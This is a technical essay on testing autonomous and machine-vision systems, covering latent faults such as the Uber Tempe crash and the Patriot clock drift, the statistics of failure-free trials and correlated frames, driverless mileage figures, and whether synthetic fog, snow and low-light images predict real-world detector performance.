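Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. If a fault causes a crash once in 100,000 trips, there is a 61% chance that it causes none in 50,000. Repeating the route also adds little test coverage if people seldom cross there in front of a car. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch, probably more than usual because of a nearby concert.

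Darkness may not have helped trigger the fault. In NTSB's table, the first classification came from radar and all the others came from lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light. The woman became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators found that people could see much further on that road at night than the recording suggests. A tester who filed the crash under "night" and collected more night images could have left the fault in place. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to NTSB, the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

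### Equal scores and different behaviour

Learned models have a similar weakness that isn't in any line of code. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. They found that these models can behave very differently in other settings.

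Training data often contain several clues that lead to the same answer. If every truck in the training images stands on gravel, a network can learn to identify trucks by their shape, by the gravel, or by some of both. Random choices made during training, such as the starting weights, may determine which clue it uses most. Held-out images from the same collection also show trucks on gravel, so networks that rely on different clues get the same score. When a truck drives onto grass, a network that relies on gravel may fail to recognize it.

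The vehicle recogniser's lab test includes no trucks at night or in snow, so its results are consistent with any field miss rate from 3.5% to 28.5%. Suppose the developer trains two copies that differ only in their starting weights. One misses 40% of trucks in snow and the other misses 80%, but they perform identically in all other conditions. Both have a lab miss rate of 2.8%, but their field miss rates are 12% and 16%.

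The later radar experiments by Li and colleagues and by Shaya fit this pattern, since networks with similar scores on standard tests scored differently once the scene changed or the vehicle was removed. But those networks differed in design or pretraining, so the results don't establish how much copies of a single design would vary.

A developer can measure the variation by training perhaps ten copies with different random choices and comparing their miss rates in each condition class. If the miss rates vary widely in snow, the training data don't determine what the network does there. Similar miss rates are less informative, because the copies may all have learned the same wrong clue. Gottschalk and colleagues found that even their most diverse networks shared many errors. The comparison also requires some snow images, and ten training runs take about ten times as much compute as one.

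Correcting such a weakness is harder than correcting a line of code. The developer has to add images or change the training method and then retrain the network, which may change its outputs in every other condition. Bishop and Bloomfield's assumption that correcting one fault does not affect the others is therefore doubtful for learned models, and a new version needs testing in the old conditions too.

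### Faults that appear when parts are combined

Parts that pass their own tests may fail when they share a computer, a power supply and a case. Failing to test the complete system is an old problem. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* listed it among the flaws in Pentagon software testing in the early 1990s, along with testing against inaccurate models.

Many of these faults affect memory, processing time or communications. *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017) reports on a 2015 survey of robotics researchers with 61 complete responses. On average, respondents thought 24% of bugs affected such resources, most often memory, the processor and network capacity. When asked about causes of failure in general, they rated hardware faults as the most frequent. Some said their systems ran for days or weeks between failures,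 others for minutes to a few hours. These are recollections, mostly from universities, and finished products may be more reliable. But a tester who measures only accuracy on stored images would miss bugs that affect resource use.

Heat can turn a shortage of processing time into a field failure. Many processors slow down when they get hot, to prevent damage. Suppose the vehicle recogniser's camera takes ten images a second and the processor needs 80 milliseconds for each, which leaves 20 to spare. On a hot day, the processor runs at 60% speed and needs 133 milliseconds. If the software queues waiting images, it has processed only 450 of the 600 images after a minute, and the newest image must wait 20 seconds for its result. A truck moving at 15 metres a second will have travelled 300 metres by then. Every label may still be correct, so the lab score doesn't change. The software could discard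 old images instead, which would keep the reports current but give the tracker fewer images of each truck.

A slow memory leak, like the Patriot's clock error, builds up as the system runs. If a program loses 50 megabytes of memory an hour and has 4,000 megabytes spare, it runs normally for 80 hours and then stops. An eight-hour test would end with 90% of the spare memory still free, and a tester who looked only at the output would not notice the leak.

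Compression can also make the model in use differ from the one that was tested. Developers often train a network on large computers and then shrink it to fit a drone by removing some of its internal connections or storing its numbers with fewer digits. With eight binary digits, each number can take only 256 values, so the developer has to choose the range those values cover, often from a sample of typical images. If the sample gives a range from 0 to 10, anything above 10 is stored as 10. Bright snow might produce values of 12 and 14, and the compressed network would then lose a difference that the full network keeps.

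A lab test on clear and hazy days might show no loss from compression. If compression raised the vehicle recogniser's miss rate in snow from 60% to 75%, its field miss rate would rise from 14.0% to 15.5%, while its lab rate stayed at 2.8%. The tester should therefore run the compressed version on the drone's own processor in every condition class. Counting the images on which the compressed and original versions give different answers also helps, because improvements on some images can offset new errors on others in the overall rate.

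### Tests for latent faults

Since a fault stays hidden until its trigger occurs, more of the same testing may be useless.

| Fault | A test that would trigger it | A test that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot clock error | one run of more than 20 hours with a fast target | any number of eight-hour runs |
| Tempe tracking error | a person with a bicycle crossing away from a crosswalk | thousands more laps without such a crossing |
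| Slow processing in heat | the real processor, hot and under full load | stored images on an office computer |
| Compression error in snow | the compressed model on snow images | the compressed model on clear-day images |

In a long-run test, the tester leaves the complete system on, without a restart, for longer than any planned mission and records its memory use, queue lengths, temperature and clock error as well as its outputs. A steady drift in one of these gives a warning before the first failure, as the Israeli data did. GAO mentions the Army's endurance test of the Patriot only among the steps that followed the attack. Some faults give no such warning. A 32-bit millisecond counter, for example, works correctly for 49.7 days and then returns to zero. Few test programmes can wait that long, so the tester has to know that the counter exists and start it near its limit.

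In fault injection, the tester breaks something on purpose, for instance by cutting off the camera, delaying a message or filling the disk, and watches how the rest of the system responds. If the vehicle recogniser keeps analysing the last image after the camera stops, it will go on reporting a truck that has left. Netflix injects faults into its live service to check situations it can't test in-house, according to Gazzola and colleagues. Doing this to an armed system in service would be reckless, so the tester must use a bench or a closed range. The method covers only breakdowns somebody has thought of, and it can't measure how often they happen in use.

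To test for faults caused by heat and load, the tester puts the real computer, in its real case, into a heated chamber and gives it the busiest scenes it is likely to meet. The main measurement is the delay between taking an image and reporting a truck in it, and the slowest reports matter more than the average. Heat and load belong in the same test because a processor may handle either one alone but fall behind when it faces both. Chamber tests usually leave out dust in the fans, direct sun on the case and vibration, so a system that passes at 45 °C in the chamber may still slow down at 40 °C in a desert.

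Testers can degrade a sensor deliberately by putting mud on the lens, loosening the mounting, or setting the camera's clock a tenth of a second wrong. If the software combines the camera with a second sensor, the clock error makes a truck moving at 15 metres a second appear in two places 1.5 metres apart. These tests are cheap and use the real hardware, but mud applied by hand may differ from a week's dirt, and each sensor can degrade in more ways than anyone can test. They are better for checking whether the system detects a bad sensor than for predicting a miss rate.

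To replay field logs, the tester feeds recorded sensor data into a new version of the software and compares its outputs with those of the old version. This tests the software under conditions that nobody would have thought to list, and the tester can repeat them exactly. Replay requires a recording, which the US Army often lacked in 1991. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided against external ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli recordings revealed the drift in the Patriot's tracking.

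Replay is harder for systems that act on what they detect. If new software brakes earlier than the old, the recorded images no longer match the car's position, and a simulator has to supply the rest. In the Tempe crash, the Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove, and Volvo later used simulation to find out what it would have done. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 simulated variations of her movement. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it couldn't reveal faults that appear only when the sensors work less than ideally. Replay also misses timing faults if the tester runs the log on a faster computer than the one in the vehicle, or lets the software take as long as it needs for each image.

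## How many tests are needed and what they can prove

The number of trials testers need in each condition depends on how low a failure rate they want to claim and on how many of those trials are independent.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials, each drawn independently from the conditions of use. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a run of n successes would be surprising for a system this bad, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. The required number of trials is:

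n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability p is about 3/n, so 300 successes support the claim that p is below 1%. The bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
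|---|---|---|
| below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| below 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed by almost 60%, because the tester must use the probability of at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. After one failure in 300 trials, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below 1.6%.

Testers have to set the number of trials in advance. If a tester plans 299 trials but, after a single miss, extends the test to 473, allowing that one miss, a system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a reliability claim only for the same version of the software, so if the developer repairs the fault, the count starts again from zero.

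A system usually has to perform much better than the claim requires to pass a test without a failure. A recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.5% satisfies a claim of "below 1%", but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. With a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% describes how hard the test is for a bad system to pass. If the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a run without failures would be at most 5%. This is easy to confuse with the probability that the failure rate is below the bound, which can't be calculated without some belief about the system before the test.

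### From test results to a field rate

The vehicle recogniser misses 2% of trucks even on clear days, so it has almost no chance of passing 300 trials without a miss. Its tester has to measure the miss rate in each class and use the earlier formula for the field rate, Σ fᵢeᵢ, where fᵢ is the share of field trucks in class i. If the tester measures eᵢ on nᵢ trucks, the estimate has this margin:

95% margin ≈ ±1.96 × √(Σ fᵢ²eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)/nᵢ)

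If the system misses 1, 5, 15 and 30 trucks in the four classes, with 50 trucks tested in each, the estimated field miss rate is 14.0%, ±3.7 points. This margin covers only chance variation in the test results and treats the field shares as exact. If snow accounts for 15% of the trucks in the field instead of 10%, and clear days for 45% instead of 50%, the estimate rises to 16.9%.

The formula cannot be used for a class without tests, because nᵢ is zero. The tester can still set limits on the field miss rate, since the miss rate in that class must lie between 0 and 100%. If the recogniser's measured rates are taken as exact, the two tested classes contribute 3.5 percentage points to the field rate. The untested classes, night and snow, together hold 25% of the trucks and could contribute from 0 to 25 points. The field miss rate therefore lies between 3.5% and 28.5%.

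More clear-day images do not narrow this 25-point range, because its width equals the share of trucks in untested classes. With 900 clear-day trucks and 100 in haze or rain, the 3.5 points have a margin of ±1.54, and another 8,100 clear-day trucks would reduce that only to ±1.48. If the tester measured the miss rate in snow precisely, only night would remain untested, and the range would shrink to between 9.5% and 24.5%.

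An assumption can narrow the range too. If night and snow are each at least as hard as haze, together they contribute at least 2.5 points and the lower limit rises to 6.0%. The assumption is reasonable for a daylight camera, but no test supports it. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) recommends that defence testers label an estimate "demonstrated" if they observed it directly and "inferred" if it depends on a model, and that they report how much an inferred estimate changes with its assumptions. A buyer who sees the 6.0% limit should therefore also see the limit without the assumption, which is 3.5%.

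### Frames from the same flight

All these calculations assume independent trials, but frames from one flight are not independent because they share the same conditions. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a flight are. It is 0 if results from the same flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if every frame in a flight gives the same result.

With m frames per flight, the variance of a flight's average result is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for m independent frames. Each frame contributes its own variation, and each pair of frames adds a shared part. Dividing the total number of frames by this factor gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative:

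independent frames = total frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Thirty flights with 100 frames each produce 3,000 frames. If the correlation between frames from the same flight is 0.5, the effective sample size is 3,000 divided by 50.5, or about 59 independent frames.

| Flights | Frames per flight | Total frames | Worth in independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 |
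| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 60 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 545 |

Recording a hundred times as many frames on the same 30 flights adds almost no information. Spreading 3,000 frames over 300 flights makes them about nine times as informative.

If the recogniser made no errors in the original 3,000 frames, a tester who counted frames would claim a miss rate below 0.1%. But those frames are worth only 59 independent ones, which raises the bound to about 5%. This figure is approximate because the formula that gives 59 describes the spread of an average, not the chance of a run without errors. A cautious tester would count flights instead, and thirty flights without a miss support the claim that the recogniser misses a truck on fewer than 10% of flights.

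A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. The differences between the vehicle recogniser's four condition classes alone give two looks at the same truck a correlation of 0.27, and anything else that persists through a flight, such as a net over the truck, raises it. Testers can estimate the correlation by comparing how much the miss rate varies between flights with how much it would vary if all frames were independent. Flights can also be correlated, because ten flights on one afternoon share the same weather and often the same trucks.

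### Dividing a test budget

With a fixed number of trials, the tester has to choose how many go to each class. For the most precise estimate of the total harm from misses, the number in class i should be proportional to:

hᵢ × fᵢ × √(eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)) / √cᵢ

Here hᵢ is the harm from one miss and cᵢ is the cost of one trial. The variance of a single result, eᵢ(1 − eᵢ), is largest at a miss rate of 50% and small when the system nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

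The table shows three ways to divide 1,000 independent trucks among the vehicle recogniser's classes, assuming equal costs. In the last column, a miss in snow does three times as much harm as any other miss, perhaps because no other sensor would find the truck.

| | By field share | Most precise field rate | Snow misses three times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 500 | 266 | 194 |
| Haze or rain | 250 | 286 | 208 |
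| Night | 150 | 262 | 191 |
| Snow | 100 | 186 | 407 |
| Margin for the field miss rate | ±1.8 points | ±1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| Margin for the snow miss rate | ±9.6 points | ±7.0 points | ±4.8 points |

A tester can learn much more about snow with hardly any change in the margin for the field rate. If a truck cost four times as much to test in snow as in the other classes, the formula would halve the number of snow trucks relative to those classes.

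The formula requires the miss rates that the test is supposed to measure. A tester can start by assuming a 50% miss rate for classes where it is unknown, run a small first round, and use the results to divide the rest of the budget. If the system detects all of the first ten trucks in a class, however, the estimated variance is zero and the formula assigns that class no further trials, even though ten detections show only that the miss rate is below 26%. Every class therefore needs a minimum number of trials.

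The National Research Council also suggests adding trials for weaknesses that developers found and fixed late, even if the test then no longer matches the expected pattern of use. It acknowledges that the budget is often too small for an operational test long enough to give a precise reliability estimate.

### Failures too rare to test for

Under the zero-failure rule, showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this to systems such as aircraft controls. If the system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about ten billion hours, the first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. That one failure would still give only a very rough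 estimate of the rate.

Fifty drones that each fly ten hours a day log 182,500 hours in a year. A year without a failure would support a claim of less than one failure in about 61,000 hours, provided the hours are independent and cover the conditions of use. That is useful for a drone but far below what engineers expect of aircraft controls.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, reached a similar limit with a Bayesian argument. Suppose that an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates r. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is as follows, with both integrals running over all rates from zero upwards:

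∫e^(−2rt) dr / ∫e^(−rt) dr = (1/2t) / (1/t) = 1/2

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of failing in the next 1,000. A stronger prediction requires either a much longer test or some other reason to believe the system is reliable.

Redundant software doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with two failing together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 failures per 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

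For road vehicles, the best-known figures come from the research institute RAND. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to match or beat American drivers, with 95% confidence throughout:

| What the miles must establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles, for comparison | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
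| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The first result follows from the zero-failure rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. Estimating a rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years for 275 million miles and about 500 years for 11 billion.

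Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because they are based on a known, fixed human rate. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that beat it at the start of a long test might no longer do so at the end.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

The zero-failure rule uses no information from before the first trial. Developers usually have some, such as simulation results or the record of similar systems, and Bayesian methods can combine it with the test results. An assessor may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 80% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", but a Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible rate, and infinitely many such distributions fit the statement. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors often pick one that is mathematically convenient, and that this choice strongly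 affects the answer when a test produces few failures or none.

Conservative Bayesian inference instead uses whichever of those distributions gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Suppose the assessor is θ sure that the failure rate is at most ε and wants to claim that it is below a larger value, p. After a test without failures, the worst distribution is simple. It puts the favourable probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still counts as good, and the rest just above p, where a bad system has the best chance of passing. Bayes' rule then gives:

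confidence after n successes = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the claim "below 1%", with ε at 0.1%, the number of successes needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on the prior belief:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Successes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test, so buyers should examine the reasons for that prior belief as closely as the trials. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior belief partly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. A lab test that left out night and snow would be a poor basis for 90% confidence in the vehicle recogniser.

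In its basic form, the method also assumes a finished system, unchanging conditions, a constant chance of failure per mile, and independence between miles. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) relaxes the assumption of unchanging conditions. In its example, a car has driven through an autumn and winter without failure and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% sure that driving in spring and summer is no more dangerous, because adverse situations should drop from 14% to 9% of the total. On these figures, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

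The short paper omits its proof, so its figures need checking before anyone relies on them. It gives a minimum confidence of 84.4% after 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones. But an 80% chance that the failure rate is one in 10,000 scenarios and a 20% chance that it is just over one in 1,000 can satisfy all the stated constraints, and the same 200 scenarios then give a confidence of 82.7%, below the stated minimum. The reasoning also works only when the new conditions are believed to be no worse than those already tested, so a developer who has tested the vehicle recogniser in summer can't use this reasoning to reduce the number of trials in snow.

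Reliability-growth models estimate the current version's failure rate by fitting a curve to the rates after earlier repairs and extending it. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate per input dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Running the tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. Even for software that receives one input a minute, tested at 1,000 times that speed, they estimated that six programs would need between 19 and 66 years of testing.

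Extending a reliability curve into the future assumes that later repairs will work as well as earlier ones and that the mix of inputs will stay the same. Zhao and colleagues accept the use of such curves for planning the development of driverless cars but reject basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Disengagements could fall because the software improved, but also because the roads were easier or the drivers became slower to intervene.

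### Driverless mileage in 2025 and 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had driven over 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo reported more than 220 million by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June.

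This is enough for strong claims about injuries. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% confidence interval for those three crashes is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be a reduction of about 85%. Showing a difference this large takes far fewer miles than showing the 20% improvement in the RAND calculation.

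Waymo compiled these results itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, publishes the underlying data, and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. Comparisons with human drivers also depend on how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo adjusts for this in the figure for all injuries but not in the figure for serious injuries.

For single cities, the same data can be much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in three areas, but the evidence behind the three figures differs:

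| Area | Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none if the cars were no safer than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

The Atlanta result alone would not justify a claim that the cars are safer there.

Deaths are still too rare for a conclusion about the death rate. Waymo's total mileage is just short of the RAND figure of 275 million miles, which applies only if nobody dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Even a fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths and doesn't report them separately.

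These miles don't reduce the uncertainty about conditions they didn't include. The cities in the data get little or no snow, and the comparisons cover only surface streets because Waymo still has limited freeway mileage. Analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). If Waymo moved into a snowy city, its failure rate in snow would be as uncertain as the vehicle recogniser's.

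The total also combines many software releases. Waymo says splitting the data by release would weaken the statistics, and it judges each new release by a separate safety process before deployment. Between March and June 2026, the fleet added about 50 million miles. At that pace, a single release would have to run on the whole fleet for about 16 months to reach 275 million miles.

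## Using simulated and degraded images for missing conditions

A tester may need images of hundreds of trucks in snow or fog but can't control the weather. Real test sets for bad weather are often small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that *Foggy Driving*, a set of real road scenes, has only 101 images. If each image held one independent object, a measured miss rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. Testers therefore also use artificial images, which they make by altering stored photographs with a formula, rendering scenes from a three-dimensional computer model, or generating images with a trained network.

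### How testers make the images

Altered images start as photographs taken in good conditions. To imitate camera shake, for example, software replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbours along a short line. Objects stay in the same place, so the original labels remain correct. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) imitated low light by converting pixel values back into amounts of light, cutting the light to between 33% and 4.5% of its original level, adding sensor noise and turning the result back into an image. Darkening the photograph alone would not reproduce the noise of low light. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel's count varies by about 1% when it collects 10,000 photons, but by about 10% when it collects 100.

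In a rendered scene, software calculates the picture from models of the objects, the light and the camera. The position of every object is already recorded, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The tester can also repeat a flight and change only the weather. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, kept the scenes and flight paths of an earlier rendered collection and added weather and seasons, which gave them matching frames in clear and adverse conditions for testing software that detects drones. But rendered snow includes only the effects that somebody modelled, so a test could leave out, for example, snow settling in the folds of a truck's canvas.

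An image-generating network learns from many photographs and then produces new images, often guided by an outline of the scene. It can add snow to a picture of a truck without anyone having to model the snow. However, it may also change the truck's shape or remove the truck, so the tester has to check the labels again.

### A formula for fog

The standard fog formula follows light from an object to the camera. In each metre of fog, droplets scatter the same small share β of the remaining light out of its path. After d metres, the share left is:

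t = e^(−βd)

The droplets also scatter daylight towards the camera. Call the object's own brightness J and the brightness of thick fog A. An object exactly as bright as the fog must look the same at every distance, so the scattered light has to replace what the object's light loses. The camera therefore records:

I = Jt + A(1 − t)

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. In the following invented example, visibility is 500 metres, and the brightness is 40 for the truck, 100 for the grass and 200 for the fog.

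| Distance | Light left | Truck | Grass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100% | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 100 m | 55% | 112 | 145 | 33 |
| 250 m | 22% | 164 | 178 | 13 |
| 500 m | 5% | 192 | 195 | 3 |

The fog adds the same amount of light to the truck and the grass, so the difference between them shrinks in proportion to t.

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back, so *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) multiplies the returning signal by e^(−2βd), where β is the fog's attenuation coefficient and d is the distance to the object. At the paper's setting for about 50 metres of visibility, a lidar pulse reflected by an object 25 metres away returns at 5% of its clear-air strength, while a camera receives 22% of the object's light.

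The standard formula is least reliable in thick fog. For *SynFog* (2024), researchers photographed a colour chart in an indoor fog chamber and recreated the chamber in rendering software. As the fog thickened, the colours in their fuller simulation changed as they did in the real photographs, but the colours from the formula did not.

Visibility alone also does not fully describe a fog, because droplet sizes differ. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that, in simulated lidar tests, a calculation from visibility alone gave clearly higher detection accuracy in strong fog than one that included droplet sizes. The two gave similar results in moderate fog.

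### From ImageNet-C to aerial benchmarks

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, established the practice of testing networks on a fixed set of altered photographs. Its 15 alterations include noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Other researchers later applied these alterations to driving scenes.

Newer benchmarks tie severity to measurable quantities. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, compares artificial rain and snow with real photographs. Each severity level has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real weather images on selected measures of appearance. This makes the artificial images more plausible, but it doesn't show whether the models that do best on them also do best in real weather.

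*AegisBench* covers drones that search for missing people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors of different designs: Faster R-CNN, RT-DETR and YOLOv11. They used 862 lower-altitude images showing 1,097 people and 101 high-altitude images showing 337. They applied nine alterations at three severities and set each detector's threshold on clear images, as an operator would before a flight. The table gives the range of recall across the three detectors at the highest severity.

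| Condition | Lower-altitude images | High-altitude images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88–89% | 75–79% |
| Glare from water | 63–67% | 61–68% |
| Smoke | 30–39% | 15–41% |
| Dust | 5–16% | 7–10% |
| Rain | 78–86% | 0.3–6% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

No detector found anyone at the lowest light level, which is a dim dusk exposure, not complete darkness. A measure that covers all thresholds also fell to almost zero, so a lower threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. An operator would have seen only frames without detections, which look the same whether nobody is there or the system has failed to detect someone.

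The large difference in rain may come from the test itself rather than from altitude. The software scales blur and rain streaks to the size of the image. Most people in both sets occupy a similar number of pixels, but at the highest severity, motion blur covers 100 pixels in a high-altitude image and 16 in a lower-altitude one. The high-altitude test therefore smears a person far more. Anyone testing the vehicle recogniser should scale blur to the size of the truck.

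Smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, but YOLOv11's recall on the lower-altitude images was 39% in smoke and 6% in dust. Simulated images that match real weather in one property, such as contrast, may therefore be easier or harder for a detector than the real conditions. Glare raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655, so a tester who measured only recall would have missed much of the glare's effect.

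These alterations are for ordinary cameras. A darkened colour photograph doesn't show what a thermal camera would record, because thermal cameras detect heat, and a fog formula for visible light doesn't produce a radar echo. Even a simulation built for a particular sensor can be a poor match. Event cameras, for example, record changes in brightness instead of full pictures, and *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) reports that detectors trained only on event data from CARLA, a driving simulator, did poorly on real data. Their performance improved almost in proportion to the share of real data in training.

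### Whether the results carry over to real conditions

Simulated tests can miss failures if they are easier than real conditions, or lead engineers to work on failures that don't occur in use if they are harder. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 combined different kinds of measures, such as how well the sensor data match and how the car behaves. Combining them matters because more realistic images don't establish that a test gives the correct result.

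Testing the same models on artificial and real conditions gives more direct evidence. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, trained on one set of clear street photographs. It scored them on similar photographs altered with the ImageNet-C corruptions at middle severity, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. A correlation of 1 between the two scores would mean that the artificial score predicted the real one perfectly, up to a fixed scale and offset.

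| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial conditions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing models. Their results support this for snow but not for fog, where artificial frost was a better guide than artificial fog. The brightness test was a poor substitute for night because ImageNet-C makes images lighter instead of darker. The overall correlation may also be high partly because stronger networks do better in almost any condition. To find out how much the artificial weather adds, a tester would have to compare its predictions with those from clear-weather scores alone.

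A high correlation also doesn't mean that the artificial test gives the correct failure rate. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the correlation would be 1. A buyer could use the artificial test to choose the best model, but would overestimate its score in real snow by 20 points.

Earlier results are similarly mixed. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) compared 24 models and found that how well a model handled shifted or recoloured images was a good predictor of its robustness to natural changes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs. But one of those methods, altering the training images in more varied ways, didn't help on two other collections with natural changes.

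For low light, results on simulated and real images agreed best when the simulation carefully modelled sensor noise. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) reports an experiment that matched people in well-lit images with people in real dark images and artificially darkened the well-lit images to the same light level. A detector's average results on the real and artificial dark images were statistically indistinguishable. The results differed under a stricter standard for the position of the box around each person, perhaps because annotators had labelled the dark images less accurately.

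Training a detector on artificially darkened images and then testing it on them can overstate how well it will work at night. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained YOLOv11 on the two milder levels of artificial darkness, and its recall at the darkest level rose from zero to 19%. On 300 real night images, it found four of 759 people, compared with two before retraining. The real images showed lit city streets instead of rescue scenes, so darkness was not the only difference. Even so, the artificial test alone would have suggested a large improvement that barely appeared in the real images.

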